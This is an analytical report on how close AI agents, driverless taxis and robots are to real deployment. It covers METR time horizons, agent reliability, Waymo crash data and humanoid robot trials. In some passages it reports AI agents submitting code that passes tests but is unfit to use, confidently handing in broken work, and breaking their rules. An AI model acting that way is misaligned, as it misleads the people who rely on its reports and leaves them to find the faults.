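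Horizons at 80% success are much shorter. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on record when METR tested it, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour. For both models, the 50% horizon was roughly 11 or 12 times the 80% horizon. If that ratio still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours at most. This estimate is rough because METR fits each model's success curve with just two numbers, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

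### How far to trust the trend

METR treats its human completion times as exact, although many come from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than other professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

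An error of that kind matters little to a forecast because it multiplies every horizon by the same number, which doesn't change the growth rate. A factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of growth at the latest pace. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is.

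Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get harder at a steady rate as they get longer. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This may explain some of the growth in horizons before 2025, but it cannot explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

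Forecasts that extend the trend can depend heavily on a single assumption. The AI Futures Project models when AI will fully automate coding. According to METR, the predicted date can move from 2028 to 2050 depending on the assumption about how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. There is very little data on how that difficulty changes.

### Work that needs judgment

Nearly all the tasks behind the trend have answers that a program can check. Developers can also train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a way to recognise them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

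METR's November update included some tasks of that sort. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

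Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year before. A design can presumably barely pass a scoring threshold without being one a researcher would choose to run. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend or predict when models will do them well.

### What the tasks leave out

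METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so that agents and people start on equal terms. Most paid work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing system. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the system might need much less time. METR's first study also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Every task is for a single worker, whereas projects that take people months usually require collaboration.

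Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee with a robot.

A forecaster must assume a growth rate to turn such a gap into a delay. If horizons for computer use doubled every 3.6 months, a 40- to 100-fold gap would take 19 to 24 months to close. At seven months per doubling, it would take three to four years. METR found roughly exponential growth in the other domains it examined, but assuming the same for making coffee would be unwise, since robots improve through different kinds of data and hardware.

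For some work, the time a task takes a human may not predict at all how hard it is for an AI model. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate. Expensive jobs presumably take people longer, so models should have failed them more often if human time predicted difficulty. The METR researcher who raised this example does not know why there was no correlation.

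Even for work that closely resembles METR's tasks, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task. Suppose an agent completes half of a set of two-hour tasks, and a person spends 20 minutes checking each one and then redoes the failures from scratch. The person spends an average of 80 minutes per task, which saves a third of the time. If checking takes an hour, the saving disappears. Longer horizons don't reduce this work in proportion, either. METR expects that an agent that needs human help half as often will fail in more complicated ways, so each fix will take longer.

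### Code that passes its tests

Automatic marking can also miss faults that matter to the person who has to use the result. In August 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff judged none of it fit to add to the projects as it stood. The usual problems were missing tests and documentation, untidy formatting and poor-quality code. Eighteen jobs are too few for a precise rate, and a true rate as high as 15% could produce the same result. METR still lists the gap between the two results among its reasons for not equating an agent's time horizon with the work it can automate.

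METR followed this up in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark made from real software faults. Maintainers of some of the projects in the benchmark reviewed code that agents had written. They would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike a human programmer, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments and try again. Better instructions and a second round may therefore close much of the gap between passing the tests and being accepted, but until then somebody has to review the code.

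### Measuring reliability separately

All of these tests mainly measure how often agents succeed. Rabanser and colleagues studied how dependable agents are, using four dimensions borrowed from safety-critical engineering fields.

| Dimension | The twelve measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, a similar mix of actions, a similar order of actions and a similar cost | Little improvement |
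| Robustness | Success despite faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Already high for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes, and a score that combines both | The match is much better; telling successes from failures improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks its rules, and how serious the breaches are | Far fewer breaches |

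The measure for reworded instructions is the success rate after rewording divided by the original success rate, with a maximum of 1. If an agent handles 80 out of 100 requests, but only 60 after they are reworded (for example, from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan"), it scores 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task, to test whether confidence is higher for successes. Suppose it succeeds on three tasks, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails on two, with 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher confidence in five of them, so the agent scores 5/6, or 0.83. This score differs from a measure of whether confidence is right on average. An agent that reports 80% every time and succeeds 80% of the time is right on average, but its ratings don't help someone decide which answers to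 check.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They ran each agent on every task five times and also tested it with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed at random 20% of the time. Accuracy rose a great deal between the oldest and newest models, but an overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to solve a problem and don't always use the same one.

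Part of this result follows from how the consistency measure works. When an agent goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time, its score for that task falls from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. Agents that are starting to manage hard tasks will therefore score lower on consistency for a while. If they go on to succeed 99% of the time on every task, the score will rise to 0.96. The slow progress up to mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence that consistency will stay low as agents improve, but much stronger evidence that users of those models could not count on getting the same result twice.

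Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, each agent was tested with only one set of supporting software, and a language model judged the safety breaches. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the best available.

### Do benchmarks overstate readiness?

Figures from inside OpenAI allow a partial check on later models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. It estimates that in October, without human intervention, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates varied by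 type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These shares allow a rough comparison with METR's chart. If we take the middle of the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's type of curve through them, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that capability grew faster than reliability. But both 80% figures lie far outside the bands that OpenAI measured, so they depend on the curve having the right shape.

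The investor Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using Epoch AI's general index of capability. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is real, but this comparison probably exaggerates it. The extrapolated horizon for OpenAI is nearly nine hours, whereas METR's own measurements suggest an 80% horizon of two and a half hours or less, which would make the gap at most about ninefold.

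Naam also argues that the gap is widening. This is plausible at 80% success, because OpenAI's figure hardly changed, but there is less evidence of it at 50%. METR's longest 50% horizon was about 14 times OpenAI's internal one in March, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, and about 12 times in the autumn, though METR changed its tasks between the two dates.

Some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible because the instructions were wrong or the agent lacked access to something it needed. Naam discusses this objection. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent that completed 80% of all tasks would have completed 89% of the possible ones. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but employees will keep assigning them by accident, and agents in ordinary use have to cope with them.

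A test at Epoch AI is consistent with OpenAI's figures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Do fixed thresholds understate ability?

METR's chart may understate agents' abilities relative to people's, because it compares agents only with people who succeeded, and people often fail long tasks. Suppose four programmers finish a job in two hours each, and six others give up after four. METR would record the task as two hours long, although six of the ten people could not finish it in four. When ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR had left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the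 task.

An agent's success rate is easier to judge when compared directly with people's. Completing 50% of day-long tasks may look unreliable, but it would be a good result if the available contractors completed 40%. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look less capable than they are. An earlier study had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on those tasks. The agents' confidence also looked better calibrated, because correct answers they were sure of were no longer marked wrong.

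Long tasks may also be less of an obstacle than they appear on the chart. Cotra points out that agents have written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the goals unusually precise. Cotra also argues that most large software projects consist of smaller ones. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project into clean parts might itself take two months.

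These arguments are good reasons not to treat the 50% horizon as a ceiling on what agents can do. They are weaker evidence that agents are ready to deploy, because an employer also needs to know what happens when an agent fails. A contractor who can't finish a job usually says so, and the employer can find someone else. An agent may confidently hand in broken work, so it can need much more checking than a contractor with the same success rate. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse.

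## The road record of driverless taxis

Broken work from a coding agent usually just wastes somebody's time, but a driverless taxi can kill people, so American regulators require the companies to report their crashes. Waymo also publishes its mileage. Dividing its crashes by its miles gives a failure rate for ordinary use, which demonstrations and benchmarks cannot provide.

### From Phoenix to half a million rides a week

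Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage there at 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that anyone could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. A month later, it had 13 operating areas according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) and 15 according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

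| Date | Waymo rides a week | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Fivefold in 12 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Fivefold in 11 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000, in ten metropolitan areas | Twofold in 11 months |
| November 2026 | "More than half a million" | Unclear |

eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which gives the figures for 2023 and April 2025, projected a million rides a week by early 2026 if growth continued at the same rate. Waymo itself set a target of a million by the end of 2026. It will very probably miss. Its November figure is only a minimum, but California publishes exact counts, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, worked out from them that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was a record for the state, but only 8% above the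 peak in April.

The number of cars has grown faster than the number of rides. Boing Boing (2025) cites Time magazine's count of more than 1,500 cars in June 2025. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimated 3,067 in January 2026, and a recall in May covered 3,871.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo publishes these crash rates for them:

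| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes in the last row, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police records of crashes in the counties where its taxis run. They count the passenger vehicles that crashed, leaving out freeways, and divide that number by the miles people drove in such vehicles on the same kinds of road. They count vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make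 human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers divide the human injury rate by 0.68. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a great deal within a city. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo would have 74% fewer instead of 82%, which would not change the conclusion.

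The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the company must file under federal rules. The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

The comparison might favor the driverless cars for several reasons. Human drivers are sometimes drunk or half asleep, and often have older cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, accounted for the older cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent models only. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Its crash rate can't yet be compared with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. Empty taxis also have nobody inside to hurt, but airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag figure fell by just as much. Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day, and its five cities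 have hardly any snow.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh and two colleagues there read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted a crash if at least two of them thought a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

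The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but IIHS also counted crashes that hurt nobody. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the dense streets where its taxis spend most of their time. Both studies find an advantage in San Francisco, but its size depends a good deal on method.

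Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from a more recent period, August 2025 to March 2026, each involving an injury or an open airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars from behind, which counts against the idea that Waymos brake too sharply. Only one of the 78 crashes involved a moving Waymo hitting somebody in a way that might have been its fault. It happened near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, when the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a nine-year-old, causing minor injuries. These descriptions come mostly from Waymo's own reports, which is a real weakness for judging who was to blame.

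Critics mostly accept that the crash rate is lower but object to what the data leave out. Quartz (2026) mentions that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that a taxi which blocks a junction or an ambulance seldom appears in the federal reports. Waymo's comparison also omits an October 2025 crash that Understanding AI calls one of the most dramatic, because nothing touched the Waymo. A routing error sent a taxi that wasn't approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane just past the entrance ramp. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The omission is consistent with police data, which leave out human drivers in the same position, but it hides one kind of harm that badly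 placed stops can cause.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Driverless Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by August 2026, according to *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of the records. The first was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but it had a safety driver. In September 2025, also in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then hit the rider, according to Waymo's account as copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In Dallas in August 2026, a driver hit a man crossing the street and knocked him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to police, as reported in FOX 4's *Pedestrian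 struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. No investigation has found that a Waymo caused any of the three deaths.

Two of these crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. At the national rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over the same distance. Two deaths are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so the death rate for Waymo's cars could be a twelfth of the average or more than twice the average. The comparison is also crude because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistical test, and the 8.8 billion miles that RAND gives for a precise estimate is about 32 times as far.

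Other drivers seem to have started the two crashes, but the human figure also includes people who died through somebody else's mistake. A fair comparison that excluded the crashes would have to exclude those deaths as well.

A forecaster also cannot simply apply the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes were presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. That is a far higher share than among human drivers, but three crashes are too few to show much in either direction. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, though the result depends on how accurately the simulation represents other road users.

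### Failures that appeared only in wide use

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until October 2023. That month in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the footage of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than ten billion dollars on it.

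Pulling over is the right response to most crashes, so ordinary experience gave Cruise's engineers little reason to doubt the routine, which failed only when a person was under the car. Cruise also had few crashes to learn from. Over their whole study period, Teoh and colleagues found only 50 that a reasonable person would have reported. A company can drive millions of miles and see how its cars behave after a serious crash only a few dozen times.

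A rule of staying still after a crash can also fail. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stopped on it. Understanding AI reports that the car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off, and speculates that Waymo had made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise.

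The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 caused a different sort of failure. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many of the cars blocked streets while waiting for remote staff that the company had to suspend the service temporarily, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

No number of earlier miles could have shown this, because on an ordinary day only a few cars need help at once. The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures are independent, but in a blackout they all have the same cause. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help about 1,760 times a day across California. If a quarter of the 7,000 dark signals had led to a request, one city would have produced about as many in a day. Only a deliberate test in which much of the fleet asked for help at the same time would have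 found the limit in advance.

Drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm, but the school district in Austin had repeatedly reported Waymos driving past since the start of the 2025 school year. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix this. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question about it to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on while children were boarding. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, notes that six vehicles in total passed the bus. Its investigation was still open in June, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

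A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, so the figures could keep improving while cars continued to do this. School buses are also on the road for only a few hours on school days. The January case shows why a software fix did not solve the problem, since a person made the mistake and the system relied on that person to catch the software's mistakes.

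Freeways are the largest unsolved case. Waymo began carrying the public on them in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into roadworks, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and started again in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. The ban has no end date. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, wrote on 19 November that it would last until the company showed that its cars could detect and respond to construction zones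 and emergency vehicles.

None of Waymo's 271 million miles in the safety comparison were on freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about freeway driving. Waymo had driven few freeway miles, and after the recall the new software ran for little more than three months in ordinary traffic before it failed. No one was hurt on US 101, but entering a work site at freeway speed could have far worse consequences than a mistake in town, and the regulator acted without waiting for a crash rate.

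### What "driverless" leaves out

Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but don't normally steer them. They also deal with emergencies. After the Santa Monica crash an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one every 200 miles. That is far less often than the common belief that somebody steps in every few miles, but about five times too often to meet a standard of one intervention per thousand miles. The figure covers only stops, so it may miss advice that staff give while a car is moving.

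The operating domain is also narrow. Waymo's service area in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026. A passenger in Miami described a car that reached the boundary of its service area because of roadworks, braked abruptly and blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes until it was towed. Austin keeps a public log of problems with driverless cars, and the Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 entries for the year so far. On 1 March, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting for about two minutes.

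In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. The average ride was 4.25 miles long, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride. Human ride-hailing drivers also spend roughly two-fifths of their miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, been preparing new areas, or failed to redistribute its cars efficiently after the freeway pause. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

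Waymo doesn't publish its cost per ride, and its parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's accounts together with those of other ventures that lose billions of dollars a year. A rough calculation shows which costs are likely to matter. Half a million rides a week from 3,871 cars is about 18 rides per car per day. If a car with its sensors cost $150,000 and lasted five years, that would come to about $4.60 a ride, before electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance and depots. If each remote-assistance stop took five minutes of an agent's time at $30 an hour, remote assistance would add about ten cents a ride. On these assumptions, profit depends much more on the number of paying rides per car than on the rate of human intervention, which Brooks expected to be decisive. But Waymo also has to keep enough staff on hand for the next blackout, and those extra staff could cost more than routine remote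 assistance.

Fares don't suggest that demand is the main obstacle, at least in San Francisco. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride there cost about $20, compared with about $15 for Uber or Lyft.

### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

Waymo's rivals publish much less. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring the car from the passenger seat, and began removing these monitors in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox opened its service in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, operates in Wuhan and other cities and is the only one of the three at a scale comparable to Waymo's.

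| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million to June 2026 | No usable figure | No usable figure | Over 118 million by February 2026 |
| Rides a week | Over 500,000 | Not published | Not published | About 250,000 in October 2025 |
| Known injury crashes | 0.67 per million miles | Two in July 2025, none from August to mid-March 2026 | Five from August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | No public data |
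| Description of crashes | Published | Withheld | Published | No public data |

The American crash counts in the table come from Understanding AI. The Tesla and Zoox counts include crashes of cars with a safety driver on board. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether either company is safer than Waymo or a human driver, since seven months without injuries might reflect excellent driving or very little driving.

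In China, Apollo Go has driven far enough for a serious comparison, but the government releases no crash data, and Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts showing driverless cars crashing or causing trouble. One failure too big to hide came at the beginning of April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Like the San Francisco blackout, this fault struck many cars at once, and no one could have predicted it from the average number of miles between failures.

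### What caused the delay

Differences between American states give the best evidence on how far the law held driverless taxis back. Texas explicitly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel in 2017, and Arizona did so in early 2018. Waymo could legally have started sooner in both states, but it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix more than two years after Arizona allowed it and began limited service in Austin seven years after Texas did. The obstacle in Phoenix was probably mostly technical, since Waymo was already giving rides there with safety drivers and would have saved their wages by removing them. The reason for the delay in Austin is less clear, because Waymo may have chosen to spend its money and engineers on other cities first.

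California was stricter. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023, after months of hearings and postponements. It needed a further approval, in August 2026, to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. These rules delayed Waymo by months rather than decades. Zoox has had more legal difficulty because federal standards assume that a car has a steering wheel and pedals. Its vehicle has neither, so it needed exemptions.

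Some delays that look regulatory have a technical cause. California's freeway ban is a legal order, but Waymo would probably have had to stop driving on freeways anyway, as it did in May, because its cars kept driving into roadworks. Cruise lost its permits because of both a software fault and its dealings with officials, and nobody can say how long the suspension would have lasted if the company had been more open with them.

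The effect of money is clearest in the companies that left. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after the death in Tempe. General Motors ended Cruise's service, citing growing competition and the time and expense of building up a taxi business. Cruise had by then gone back to testing with safety drivers, while Waymo's rides were growing fivefold in a year. Waymo's growth showed that driverless taxis were possible to run, but General Motors decided that catching up would cost more than it was willing to pay.

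## Robots at work in factories, warehouses and homes

Robots were common in car plants decades before cars could drive themselves, largely because a factory owner can rebuild the factory to suit robots, while Waymo has to use city streets as they are. By the end of 2025, five million industrial robots were at work in the world's factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China has about two million of the five million.

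### Workplaces built around the robot

The first industrial robot started work at General Motors in New Jersey in 1961, lifting hot metal castings out of a machine. Most industrial robots still do that kind of job. *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, describes a welding arm that makes the same movement thousands of times a day with submillimetre precision. When the car model changes, engineers reprogram it by hand. The arm doesn't need to understand its surroundings, because fixtures hold every part in the same place and fences keep people out.

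Warehouse robots mostly follow the same principle. Amazon, which announced its millionth robot in 2025, uses low wheeled robots to carry whole shelves to its workers. Markers guide them across a floor closed to people. People still do most of the picking because the goods come in many shapes. IFR counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

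Industrial robot arms are ready for deployment in very narrow operating domains, and much of the engineering went into preparing those domains. The five million arms in operation are therefore almost no evidence that a robot could tidy a bedroom.

### How many humanoids are working

Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid the cost of rebuilding the workplace, since a machine shaped like a person could use the existing stairs, shelves and tools. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the first count of these robots by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The count includes only robots that look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, though they may have wheels instead of legs. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a looser count by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot,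 who gives an estimate, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites another by the market researcher Counterpoint.

| What was counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use | About 7,000 | Reuters, from IFR |
| Installed in 2025 for any purpose | About 20,000 | Nexithon Technologies, from Zhou |
| Actually working | Low thousands | Nexithon Technologies, from Zhou |
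| Shipped from January to September 2026 | Over 38,000 | HumanoidMegaHub, from Counterpoint |

Even the robots in the first row were often not doing productive work. IFR's secretary general told Reuters that research institutions and companies that wanted to collect training data had bought many of them. Carmakers, among the most eager early customers, had single- or double-digit numbers in their plants.

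Shipments are growing quickly, but Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and other public venues. A robot can be worth its price there if it draws a crowd, even if it can't do a shop assistant's job. Shipments are also growing more slowly than some forecasters expected. Bank of America forecast 90,000 for 2026, which would now require 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

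### One robot among 2,600

The best-documented trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, whose body shop has more than 2,600 conventional robots, according to BMW Group's *BMW Innovation*. Figure AI, a Californian start-up, supplied a humanoid called Figure 02 to take sheet-metal parts from a rack and place them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote of "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". BMW told Fortune (2025) that only one robot at a time was practising, outside production hours. The work moved to live production around March, still with one robot doing a single task.

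Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* later summed up the 11-month trial, in which the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. BMW confirmed the figure of 30,000 cars and said the work was safe and precise in Torka's press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*.

These totals allow a rough estimate of the robot's speed. It loaded three parts per cycle, so it completed about 30,000 cycles, averaging 150 seconds of running time each. The job required 84 seconds per cycle, so the robot worked at little more than half the required pace, although the running time may include early tests and waiting for the line.

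Figure AI's targets were for its robot to load correctly in over 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. Neither company's account gives the results. A ten-hour shift at full pace has about 430 cycles, so a robot that barely met the first target would make about four loading errors per shift.

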